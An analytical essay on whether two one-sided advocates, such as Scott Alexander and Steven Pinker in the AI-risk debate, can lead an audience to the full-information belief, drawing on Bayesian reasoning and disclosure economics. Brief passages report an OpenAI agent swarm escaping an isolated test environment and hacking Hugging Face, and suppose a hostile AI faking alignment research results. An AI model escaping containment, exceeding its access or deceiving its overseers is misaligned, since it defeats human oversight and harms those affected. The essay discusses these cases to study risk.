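# Adversarial advocacy as a route to truth about AI risk

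## Two one-sided cases and one audience

In adversarial advocacy, opposed parties each argue for one answer to a disputed question, and a third party who has heard both decides what to believe. Criminal courts in England and the United States work this way and so, less formally, do election campaigns. The dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity has become similar. Most people can't examine the evidence themselves, so they learn about it from advocates, who argue for one conclusion and choose evidence to support it, whether they are hired to do so or sincerely believe it. The question is whether an audience that hears a one-sided case from each side can reach the belief that all the evidence would support.

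### The two camps

The concerned camp argues that advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe, up to human extinction. The skeptical camp argues that the chance is very small, that the claim is unsupported, or that the question is badly posed.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, belongs to the concerned camp. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who wrote *Enlightenment Now* (2018), has doubted such scenarios for years. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, and the two argued in print.

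Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granted that AI has real dangers but stood by his description of most doom scenarios as "preposterous", partly because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to machines and ends in omniscience. In his view, any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a compelling argument that progress will level off just short of human ability. "At some point, this intelligence will exceed human intelligence," he wrote.

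People in and around the technology industry summarize such views as a p(doom), a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number depends heavily on which outcomes it counts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. That figure is not an overall p(doom), because it leaves out other disasters. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its prospects, such as an abhorrent regime in control of the AI. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80%, the total is 44%. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports Alexander's probability of extinction as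 between one in five and one in three.

Other pairs of advocates would also work. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) features Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong", and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about centralized control of AI. The labels in the headline of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) fit the dispute less well, because enthusiasm about AI and fear of it are separate matters. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like human-level general intelligence may already exist, but he told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk".

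### What reaches the audience

Both camps mostly show their audience evidence that favours their conclusion and leave other evidence out. Early in his letter, Alexander brings up forecasts that he says Pinker got wrong, including a 2022 guess that building larger models would not fix their trouble with simple arithmetic. Pinker's November essay opens with the most lurid passage of *AI 2027*, in which drones kill the last survivors. Either man could defend his choice, but neither passage is a fair sample of the evidence.

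Disputes draw people into arguing one side, and the same person can write quite differently without an opponent. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists arguments on both sides of nearly every estimate. For example, he writes that a hostile AI might deliberately do bad alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, which is a reason for pessimism. But such an AI would also need good alignment research to pass its own goals on to its successor, and humans might catch it faking the results.

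Evidence can also change between the source and the audience. Scher told TVW that the median view among AI researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts was something like a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes either the same survey or a closely related one. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and over half gave a probability of at least 10%. But their question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people are alive but no longer in charge.

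A lay audience cannot solve this problem by trusting whichever side has smarter people. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, points out that some smart people take the extinction claim seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. Alexander similarly writes that most alignment specialists are on one side and most other AI experts are on the other, and that he gives the two groups about equal weight.

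### An old argument for hearing both sides

The hope that opposing advocates will together inform a listener is much older than AI. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argues that in geometry all the argument lies on one side, but wherever opinions can reasonably differ, the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons. A person who knows only one set of reasons cannot weigh it against the other, however good those reasons are. Mill wants the listener to hear opinions "from persons who actually believe them" rather than in a summary by their opponents, because believers will argue for them as strongly as they can and the listener will feel their full force. Someone who has attended to both sides in this way, he argues, knows what "decides the judgment of a completely informed mind".

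Mill expected little of the advocates themselves. He thought people are usually one-sided, and observed that they suppress facts and misstate the opposing case "in perfect good faith". He conceded that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thought the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander".

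Lawyers make a similar claim for trials. In an 1824 debate in the UK House of Commons, a member answered the old argument that a defendant whose life was at stake should be refused a lawyer because the proof in such a case ought to be so clear that no lawyer could answer it. His response was "let counsel be employed on each side". The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Cronic* (1984) quotes the English judge Lord Eldon, who said that truth "is best discovered by powerful statements on both sides of the question", and treats partisan advocacy on both sides as the "very premise" of American criminal justice. The Court supported this claim with the words of earlier judges, not with any test of it.

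The facts of the case cast some doubt on the idea. The government had spent more than four and a half years investigating the defendant. His court-appointed lawyer, who practised real-estate law and had never taken part in a jury trial, had 25 days to prepare. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this gap did not by itself show that the adversarial process had broken down.

### What would count as success

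Mill's completely informed mind suggests judging two one-sided cases against the audience's full-information belief, which is what the audience would believe after seeing all the evidence that both sides hold. Economists who study disclosure use a similar standard. For example, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information.

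The full-information belief can differ from the true answer, because all the evidence that exists today may point the wrong way. An audience that weighs that evidence perfectly would then be wrong. A weather forecaster who has read every instrument and announces a 30% chance of rain has done her job whether or not it rains.

A vote at the end of a debate measures which side moved more people, and a side can win it through a good joke or a friendly crowd, without any evidence. Pinker called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and Alexander agreed that they are bad for truth-seeking.

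An experimenter who knows the answer to a question can mark an audience right or wrong without using the full-information belief. Nobody can do this yet for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and there is no set date by which we will know whether it is true. The killing in *AI 2027* takes place in mid-2030, but a 2030 without a catastrophe would be little evidence against Alexander's 20%, since his own most likely scenario puts the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to judge the audience. For now, the full-information belief is the strictest standard we can apply to an audience.

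### Ten findings

A single piece of evidence usually shifts the odds of a claim like this one without proving or refuting it, and the likelihood ratio measures the size of the shift. The ratio is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, if AI models that deceive their testers would turn up in 60% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 30% of the others, the ratio is 2. A finding that is half as likely in the worlds heading for catastrophe as in the others has a ratio of 1/2 and counts against the claim. A finding that is equally likely in both has a ratio of 1 and gives the audience no evidence either way, however alarming it looks.

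The rule for using the ratio is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A belief of 10% corresponds to odds of 1:9. One finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2:9, which is a belief of 2/11, or about 18%.

Suppose there are ten independent findings, six of which double the odds of catastrophe and four of which halve them. The audience initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, a round figure close to the survey median that Scher cited. The 10% is only a convenient starting point, because researchers' answers already reflect a good deal of evidence. The concerned camp presents its six findings and the skeptical camp presents its four.

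| What the audience hears | Calculation | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither case | none | 1:9 | 10% |
| The concerned case alone | 1 × 2⁶ : 9 | 64:9 | about 88% |
| The skeptical case alone | 1 × (½)⁴ : 9 | 1:144 | about 0.7% |
| Both cases | 1 × 2⁶ × (½)⁴ : 9 | 4:9 | about 31% |

The last row is the full-information belief. Each camp presents only true findings, at their proper strength, but an audience that hears only one camp and takes its case at face value ends up close to certainty or close to dismissal.

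The order of the two cases doesn't affect the result. An audience that hears the concerned camp first rises to 88%, and the four skeptical findings then bring it down through 78%, 64% and 47% to 31%. Averaging the camps' final figures of 88% and 0.7% gives about 44%, which is wrong. An audience that knows only those final figures can still get the right one by multiplying the two camps' odds and dividing by the starting odds (64/9 × 1/144 ÷ 1/9 = 4/9). This works only if both camps started from the same 10% and counted only their own findings, and neither condition is guaranteed for published p(doom) figures.

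### What the example takes for granted

The calculation assumes that each camp has found everything that favours it. If the skeptics had only enough money to make two of their four findings, the audience could hear both sides in full and still not reach the full-information belief.

Adversarial advocacy also assumes that the audience can weigh each finding, but the two sides often disagree about the weight itself. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Mounk told Kaplan that the agents had escaped and coordinated with one another in real time. Kaplan put the chance of extinction by AI on a level with the chance that aliens land tomorrow. A listener has to decide whether the incident doubles the odds of extinction or leaves them unchanged, and neither man can give a figure that the listener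 could check. Some skeptics would reject any attempt to put odds on extinction. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins 2026) quotes Pinker's dismissal of Alexander's percentages as "moods with decimal points".

The rule also requires independent findings, so the audience can multiply the ratios only if no finding repeats another. Someone who hears about the AI Impacts survey from Scher and later reads about it in Alexander's post may take it for two pieces of evidence. In the example, counting one of the concerned camp's findings twice raises the final odds from 4:9 to 8:9, and the belief from 31% to 47%.

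Finally, the audience has to hear both sides. Mill thought that truth has a chance only when every side "not only finds advocates, but is so advocated as to be listened to", and the second half of that condition is harder to meet. The introduction to Kaplan's interview pointed readers to an article by Matt Lutz, published the same week, on why it is time to worry about AI. Pinker's November essay takes 52 minutes to read by its publisher's estimate, and anyone who wants the other case at full strength must then read Alexander too.

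## When opponents disclose what the other side leaves out

In the ten-findings example, each camp left out everything that hurt its case, and an audience that heard both still reached the full-information belief of 31%. Milgrom and Roberts worked out when we should expect this. It depends mainly on what the audience infers from silence and how far the advocates' interests conflict. They assume hard evidence, which an advocate can withhold but can't fake, because the audience can check it once it is shown. This includes a test that anyone can rerun but not a forecast.

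### Silence as bad news

An audience can sometimes learn everything from one advocate, without an opponent. Paul Milgrom analysed this case in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose an AI developer has tested how safely its new model behaves and has a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with every score equally likely beforehand. The developer wants the audience to believe the score is high. It can publish the true score or publish nothing.

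If the audience read nothing into silence, it would guess 3, the average. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. An audience that understands this takes silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, and guesses 2. Now a developer with a 3 does better by publishing, so silence must mean a 1 or a 2, and the guess falls to 1.5. That gives a developer with a 2 a reason to publish as well. Only a developer with a 1 stays silent, so the audience can infer the score. Economists call this process unravelling.

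The same reasoning applies to the ten findings. Suppose the audience knows that there are ten, that the concerned camp has all of them, and that each one either doubles or halves the odds. The concerned camp shows only the six that double the odds. A sophisticated audience concludes that the missing four must halve them, and arrives at odds of 4:9 without hearing from a skeptic.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between advocates may be unnecessary when the audience is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the advocate's preferences. Few audiences know that much. A reader of a blog post about AI risk can usually guess what the writer wants, but not how many findings the writer had to choose from.

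### A naive audience between two opponents

A naive audience infers nothing from what advocates leave out. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advocates is not generally enough to inform such an audience, but can be when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Suppose both camps hold all ten findings. The concerned camp always wants to raise the audience's probability of catastrophe, and the skeptical camp always wants to lower it. If the audience has seen the concerned camp's six findings but only three of the skeptics' four, the odds are 8:9 and the belief is 47%. The skeptics can lower it to 31% by showing the fourth. If the audience has seen all four of the skeptics' findings but only five of the concerned camp's six, the odds are 2:9 and the belief is 18%. The concerned camp can raise it to 31% by showing the sixth. Whenever the belief differs from 31%, the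 belief with all ten findings disclosed, one of the camps can gain by showing another finding.

This audience did no strategic thinking. It didn't know how many findings existed or what either camp wanted. It relied on each camp's wish to correct the other's omissions, and that works only under these conditions:

- Whatever mistaken belief the audience holds, at least one advocate would prefer it to hold the full-information belief.
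- That advocate has the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the example, each finding must be in the hands of the camp it favours.
- The audience can check the evidence.
- Disclosure costs the advocate less than it gains.
- The audience notices what each side shows and gives it its proper weight.

Milgrom and Roberts meet the condition about who holds the evidence by making a strong assumption, that all the informed parties have identical information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most earlier work on disclosure by several parties, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assumes this. It is nearly true of two lawyers who have exchanged every document, but usually not of an AI company and its critics.

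### When adding rivals cannot reduce what comes out

Advocates also decide which evidence to produce. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) studies senders who choose what tests to run, at no cost and in public, before any of them knows the results. In general, competition can leave the audience with less information than the senders would provide if they colluded.

In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to work. Each company can let consumers find out whether its own drug works for them, or tell them nothing. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious consumers now buy. If only one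 reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because the consumers who always buy choose the rival's drug when they learn that the first doesn't work for them. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, and consumers learn nothing. Two AI developers that can each publish safety results only about their own models could be in the same position.

The outcome changes if each company can also test its competitor's drug. Each would then want to expose the other, and consumers could learn everything about both drugs.

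Gentzkow and Kamenica turn this contrast into a general condition, which they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if each sender, whatever the others are doing, can alone bring about any more informative outcome that the senders could achieve together. They prove that collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the senders want, if and only if the condition holds. If the senders would reveal more by colluding than by competing, at least one of them must prefer the more informative outcome. Under the condition, that sender could have produced it alone, so the rivals could not have settled on revealing less.

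If the senders also have access to the same set of tests, neither adding another sender nor making the senders' interests more opposed can reduce what the audience learns. Some of these games have several equilibria, meaning situations in which no sender gains by changing its own choice, and this result compares the least informative ones. Experiments on a freely available AI model come fairly close to meeting the condition, because either camp can run any test the other can, but experiments that need a company's unreleased model don't.

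Even where the condition holds, competition can serve a particular audience badly. One body of evidence counts as more informative than another only if it is at least as useful for every decision anyone might face, and many bodies of evidence can't be ranked this way. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that colluding senders might provide information more relevant to a particular decision-maker than the same senders would as rivals. Suppose two labs would publish tests of whether their models deceive people if they cooperated, but tests of whether the models can help someone make a weapon if they competed. Neither set of results is more informative in this sense, so the theorem doesn't compare them. A regulator who has to decide whether to trust the models' answers would be better off if the labs cooperated.

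### Where the correction breaks down

The disclosure argument can fail in several ways when applied to AI risk. The examples are invented, and their numbers only illustrate how large a gap each failure could leave.

Suppose one of the six findings that favour the concerned camp is an internal test result that only the developer has seen, and the developer sides with the skeptics. The concerned camp can't disclose a result it doesn't have, so the audience sees five findings for the concerned camp and four for the skeptics. It ends with odds of 2:9 and a belief of 18% instead of 31%. Hostility between the camps doesn't correct the mistake, because the only party that could correct it benefits from it.

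A sophisticated audience could still treat the developer's silence as a sign of a low score, but only if it had reason to think the test had been run. Suppose the audience gives a 50% chance that the developer ran the five-point test, and a developer without a score can't prove that it has none. The audience rates an untested model at 3, the average score. If developers with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the audience's best estimate after silence is about 2.6. A developer with a 2 therefore gains by staying silent, but a developer with a 3 still publishes, so the unravelling stops there. If the audience is 90% sure that the test was run, its estimate after silence drops to about 1.7, and only a developer with a 1 stays silent. A public register of which tests each company had run, even without the results, would therefore make silence much more revealing.

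Kartik and colleagues model two senders who each have their own separate evidence, or possibly none. They find that when disclosure and concealment are both free, each sender discloses exactly what it would if it were the only one. This is because a sender does best by leaving the audience with the most favourable impression it can, whatever the other sender reveals. In this model, the audience gains the opponent's evidence, but the opponent's presence doesn't make the developer disclose more.

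Some facts are unwelcome to both camps because advocates care about more than the audience's probability of catastrophe. If they cared only about that, any fact that lowered it would help the skeptics and any fact that raised it would help the concerned camp. But suppose researchers in both camps test models that a company lends them, and both know that the company picked which versions to lend. The audience should then trust all ten findings less. If the proper likelihood ratios were 1.5 and 2/3 instead of 2 and 1/2, the odds would be 2.25:9 and the full-information belief would be 20%. The skeptics could lower the audience's belief by eleven points by revealing this, but they would lose access to the models and cast doubt on their own published work. If they value those things more than the eleven points, they will keep quiet, and so will the concerned camp.

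Speaking in turn can also keep the audience from learning something that all sides know. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a sender may hold back information it would like the audience to have, because it expects the others to respond with something it would not like.

Other facts support a position that neither camp is arguing for. Suppose there are three possible futures: AI causes extinction, a small group uses AI to seize permanent power, or neither happens. The audience starts with odds of 1:1:8. One camp argues for the first future and the other for the third. Now suppose a finding is five times as likely in a world heading for a seizure of power as in either of the others.

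| Future | Belief before the finding | Belief after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 7% |
| Seizure of power | 10% | 36% |
| Neither | 80% | 57% |

The finding more than triples the probability of a seizure of power, but neither camp has a reason to mention it because it weakens both their cases. Milgrom and Roberts' result requires, in Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, that whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. That condition fails here. It comes closer to holding in the real dispute, since Yann LeCun worries about centralized control of AI and Scott Alexander counts an abhorrent regime among his other disasters. But in a debate billed as being about extinction, neither side has much reason to present evidence about dictatorship.

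Finally, many claims about AI risk are arguments rather than hard evidence. Examples include Alexander's claim that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability, and Steven Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity. An opponent can dispute either claim but can't settle it by producing a document. Whether rebuttal helps an audience with such claims is a separate question.

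### When publishing has a price

Disclosure also takes work. A safety researcher who wants to publish a result has to write it up, remove confidential details and answer critics. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure takes effort, adding a second sender can make the audience worse off, even if the two senders want opposite things.

Suppose a researcher who is concerned about AI risk has a finding that would put the audience's belief at 50%. If she says nothing, the audience will settle at 45%. Publishing has drawbacks for her, and she will accept them only if she gains at least five points, so on her own she is just willing to publish. Now add a skeptic with separate evidence. She thinks 50% is right, so she expects the skeptic's evidence, on average, to move the audience from 45% towards 50%. If she expects the audience to reach 47% without her, publishing gains her only three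 points, so she keeps the finding to herself, even though the skeptic is her opponent. The audience then sees the skeptic's evidence but not hers, and can end up less informed than if the skeptic had stayed out.

Concealment can also be costly, and that reverses the effect. In January 2015 the U.S. car-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. Suppose a developer wants its audience's estimate to be high. Publishing its own test results would put the audience at 50%, and silence would leave it at 55%. Avoiding the risk of a fine is worth five points to the developer, so it is just willing to publish. If it expects a critic's evidence to bring the audience down to 53% anyway, hiding the results gains it only three points, and publishing is clearly better. When concealment is costly, another sender therefore always benefits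 the audience, both by adding evidence and by making the other senders more open.

The two results suggest that rival advocates and a legal duty to disclose work well together. Kartik and colleagues draw a warning for courts, where producing evidence is expensive, and say their results qualify the case for adversarial procedures. The cost of finding evidence in the first place raises further problems, which they leave aside.

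### How people read silence in the laboratory

Milgrom and Roberts' results for a sophisticated audience rest on an assumption about how people treat silence, which economists have tested. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) ran an experiment with 173 participants at the University of Nottingham that was much like the five-point safety test. In each of 30 rounds, a computer gave a sender a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal the number or send a blank message, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Nobody learned the results between rounds.

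Some receivers faced one sender, while others faced two, each with a separate number. After guessing both numbers, the receiver named a preferred sender. The computer paid that sender with 75% probability and the other with 25% probability, which gave the senders a reason to compete for the receiver's favour, and they revealed more in response.

| Sender's number | Revealed by a lone sender | Revealed by competing senders |
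|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

In theory, even a lone sender should disclose every number above 1. Competition brought senders closer to this, but they still hid more than half of the 2s.

Receivers were not significantly more sceptical of silence when senders competed, although silence then hid lower numbers. When a lone sender stayed silent, the hidden number averaged 1.85 and receivers guessed 2.29 on average. When competing senders stayed silent, the hidden numbers averaged 1.62 and receivers guessed 2.23. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed about 3. Relative to that guess, receivers made about 62% of the correction that the senders' behaviour called for with a lone sender, and about 55% with two. Sheth had expected receivers to be more suspicious when they saw one sender's number next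 to another's blank, but their guesses were much the same whether or not the other sender had revealed.

Receivers with two senders still earned more overall, because they saw more numbers and reported those accurately. They also nearly always preferred a sender who revealed a number over one who didn't. This suggests that an audience can reward disclosure without understanding what it means when a sender withholds information.

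Sheth's experiment has only a limited resemblance to the AI dispute. Each sender held its own number and competed to be chosen, whereas the two AI camps disagree about the same fact. Neither sender could reveal what the other was hiding, so the experiment tested how people interpret silence but did not test Milgrom and Roberts' argument about opposed parties.

In another experiment, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, had sellers disclose information selectively to bidders. Competition led sellers to disclose more, but it also made bidders more naive, which offset the benefit of the extra disclosure. Just describing the situation as competitive rather than as a monopoly was enough to make bidders more naive. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people who feel safer take less care.

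The theory does not guarantee that better-informed listeners will protect naive ones. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, model markets in which some consumers fail to draw conclusions from what a seller leaves out. They find that neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated consumers necessarily protects these consumers, and that having many sophisticated consumers is one of the conditions under which firms exploit the naive ones.

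Outside the laboratory, advocates more often show the best items from a pool of unknown size than stay completely silent. A developer that runs one safety test and publishes a 5 tells its audience much more than a developer that runs twenty and publishes the best score. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) used a one-sender experiment to separate the effect of this selection from that of plain concealment, and their results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions. Farina and Leccese (2025) found that senders disclosed more of their bad news when they had two attributes to report on instead of one. A missing figure may be harder to explain when the sender has published the other one.

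Penczynski and colleagues' result is the most worrying for public arguments about AI, if it applies to beliefs as well as bids. Listeners who expect an advocate on each side may assume that anything important will come out, and pay less attention to what is missing. But an unpublished test result stays hidden in a debate unless the opponent also has it.

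## Why opposed advocates may search harder than one neutral investigator

The disclosure argument assumes that advocates already have their findings, but somebody first has to run the experiments and read the documents. If the skeptics in the ten-findings example had made only two of their four findings, full disclosure by both camps would leave the audience at 64% instead of 31%.

Under some conditions, a single investigator whose job is to look for evidence on both sides will search only one side because of how she is paid, even if she has no bias.

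### Why one investigator stops halfway

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied how to motivate people to collect evidence with decision-based rewards, which depend on the decision and not on the evidence supplied. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993), an earlier lecture, presents a simple version of the analysis, with the example of a lawyer whose client pays according to the verdict and the damages, whatever the quality of the lawyer's case. Tirole thinks such rewards are common because it is hard to describe in a contract the information one hopes to receive.

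His model can be applied to a government that chooses among restricting the development of the most powerful AI models (A), repealing restrictions it already has (B), and leaving the law alone (the status quo). There may be a piece of evidence for A and a piece of evidence for B. Searching for each piece costs K and succeeds with probability x. The government chooses A if it sees evidence only for A, B if it sees evidence only for B, and the status quo if it sees both pieces or neither. For now, nobody can hide what they find.

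Let x be 0.4 and K be 1. An investigator who searches on both sides can expect these results:

| What she finds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for A only | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | A |
| Evidence for B only | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | B |
| Evidence for both | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | Status quo |
| Nothing | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Status quo |

An investigator who finds both pieces of evidence has done the most useful work possible, but the government keeps the status quo, as it would if she had done nothing. A reward based on the decision is therefore the same in both cases. Paying her for the status quo would mean paying her even if she did nothing, so the government promises her a reward w only if it chooses A or B.

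If she searches on one side only, she earns the reward 40% of the time. If she searches on both, she earns it 48% of the time. The second search adds only eight points because a second finding cancels the first. It costs her 1, so she will do it only if w is at least 1/0.08, or 12.5. In general:

- One search is worth xw − K to her.
- Two searches are worth 2x(1 − x)w − 2K.
- The second search is therefore worth doing only if w is at least K / (x(1 − 2x)).

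The investigator has a 48% chance of earning the reward of 12.5, so the government pays her 6 on average, although her two searches cost her only 2. The government can't negotiate a lower payment, because at that reward she could make a profit of 4 by searching once and stopping. She must make at least that much from searching twice to be willing to do it.

If x is 0.6, the investigator wins the reward 60% of the time if she searches once and 48% of the time if she searches twice. Because the second search lowers her chance of being paid, no reward is large enough to make her do it. Tirole shows that this is true whenever x is above 1/2, even if the rewards for A and B differ. Raising the reward for A makes her more reluctant to look for evidence that might cancel it. A more skilled investigator has a stronger reason to stop after one search.

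### What changes with two advocates

Now suppose the government hires two people and pays one a reward only if the government chooses A, and the other only if it chooses B. If both search, each wins 24% of the time. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. Each therefore needs a reward of 1/(0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.17, to receive 1 on average. The government pays the two advocates a total of 2 on average, exactly what their searches cost them.

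The general formula for an advocate's reward is K / (x(1 − x)), which is finite however good the advocates are at finding evidence, as long as they sometimes fail.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Reward one investigator needs | Her average cost | Reward each advocate needs | Average cost of both advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.33 | 2.67 | 6.25 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12.50 | 6 | 4.17 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 22.22 | 11 | 4.04 | 2 |
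| 0.6 | No reward works | – | 4.17 | 2 |

The advocates do better because neither loses his own reward by finding evidence that cancels the other's. This advantage would disappear if they secretly agreed to share their pay. Tirole notes an earlier finding by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that two agents who can trade with each other behave much like a single one.

The investigator's cost of 6 also depends on the government being unable to fine her. If it could fine her 4 whenever it kept the status quo and pay her 8.5 whenever it chose A or B, she would still be willing to search on both sides, and her average pay would fall to 2. But fines don't help when x is above 1/2, because then the second search reduces her chance of winning, however large the payments and fines are.

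### What each arrangement hides

Tirole then allows people to hide evidence. A single investigator who finds evidence for both A and B will now hide one piece so that the government makes a decision and she gets paid. She is paid whenever she finds anything, which happens 64% of the time if she searches on both sides and 40% of the time if she searches on one. The second search now raises her chance of being paid by 24 percentage points, so a reward of 4.17 is enough to make her do it, and she costs 2.67 on average instead of 6. When x is above 1/2, letting her hide evidence is the only way to get her to search on both sides.

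In return, the government makes worse decisions. In the 16% of cases in which the investigator finds both pieces of evidence, it changes the law although the evidence is balanced. These cases make up a quarter of all its changes to the law. Tirole describes this as a bias towards decisions that favour a specific cause, because the investigator wants to show that she has been busy and "gotten things to move".

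Advocates make a different mistake. An advocate looking for evidence for A may find evidence for B. She will keep quiet about it, and if the advocate for B has found nothing, the government will keep the status quo when it should have chosen B. Tirole calls this a lack of decisiveness. Suppose that each advocate also has an independent 10% chance of finding the other side's evidence. The government would then wrongly keep the status quo in about 6.5% of cases, because an advocate is hiding evidence that would have justified a change. It would wrongly change the law in about 4.8% of cases, because the winning advocate is hiding evidence that would have cancelled her own. On balance, the government would keep the status quo too often.

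Some opponents can catch each other hiding or distorting evidence. Palumbo, in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, extends the model and finds that advocates of special interests leave less room for manipulation by monitoring each other, and that this works better than penalties for detected manipulation. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) adds that opposed advocates improve a decision-maker's information when something, such as verification or legal liability, sufficiently limits misrepresentation. Without such limits, hearing from two sources may not improve that information.

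### Searching in turn

So far both advocates have searched once, at the same time. But a search can take months, and each side may learn what the other has found before finishing its own search. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) divides the search into two periods to see what difference this makes.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that evidence for a given cause exists, and a 50% chance of finding it in one period if it does. The first search then succeeds 40% of the time, as before. If it fails, the evidence is less likely to exist, so a second search succeeds only a third of the time. Each period of searching costs 1.

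If the advocate for A finds evidence in the first period, the advocate for B can no longer win, but he can still find evidence that returns the government to the status quo. The government has to pay him 3 when the status quo prevails, or he will stop searching. It then has to pay him 6 for an outright win, because otherwise he might do better by not searching and collecting the 3. Each advocate receives 3 on average, so the two together cost the government 6, while their searches cost them only 3.2. Most of the extra 2.8 arises because the government has to reward the status quo, which an advocate might hope to collect on without searching.

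Having the advocates search in turn lowers the average cost from 6 to 3.6. The advocate for A searches for two periods, and then the advocate for B does the same, knowing what A's advocate found. The government can now base the reward for B's advocate on that result. If A's advocate found evidence, B's advocate earns 3 for restoring the status quo. If not, he earns 3 for winning. Either way he gets paid only if he finds something, so a decision-based reward works as well as a reward for evidence.

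Searching in turn takes longer, because the government waits four periods instead of two. If it can wait only two, each advocate gets one period, and the chance of finding evidence for a given cause falls from 60% to 40%. Beniers and colleagues give national budgets as an example. Spending ministries first make the case for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. A published essay followed by an opponent's reply has the same order, and the person who replies knows which claims are worth checking.

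Knowing how a rival is doing can also discourage people in the laboratory. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reports an experiment in which subjects could gather evidence to make a task less risky. When they knew nothing about their peers, competitive rewards could be associated with more evidence gathering than noncompetitive ones. When they knew what their peers were doing and how well it was working, competitive rewards were associated with less. The subjects did not argue for opposite conclusions, so the experiment only indirectly supports the claim that advocates search less when they can see that they are losing.

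### Advocates who believe their own case

Tirole's advocates are indifferent to the truth and search for pay. Most people who argue about AI risk care about the answer, and many would argue without pay. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser of this kind. He wants the decision-maker to make the right decision, and disagrees only about what that decision probably is. The decision-maker can't pay him for effort or for results. Che and Kartik note that the decision-maker could be the general public, whose decision is simply the belief it forms.

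Suppose a government has to choose how strict its safety rules for new AI models should be, on a numerical scale where the best choice equals the size of the danger. The government's best guess of the danger is 0 and a researcher's is 1, and each expects their own guess to be off by about 1 (a variance of 1). The researcher can run a study whose result has an error of the same typical size, so each of them should move halfway from their own guess to the result. If the result is 2, the government moves to 1 and the researcher to 1.5, which shrinks their disagreement from 1 to 0.5.

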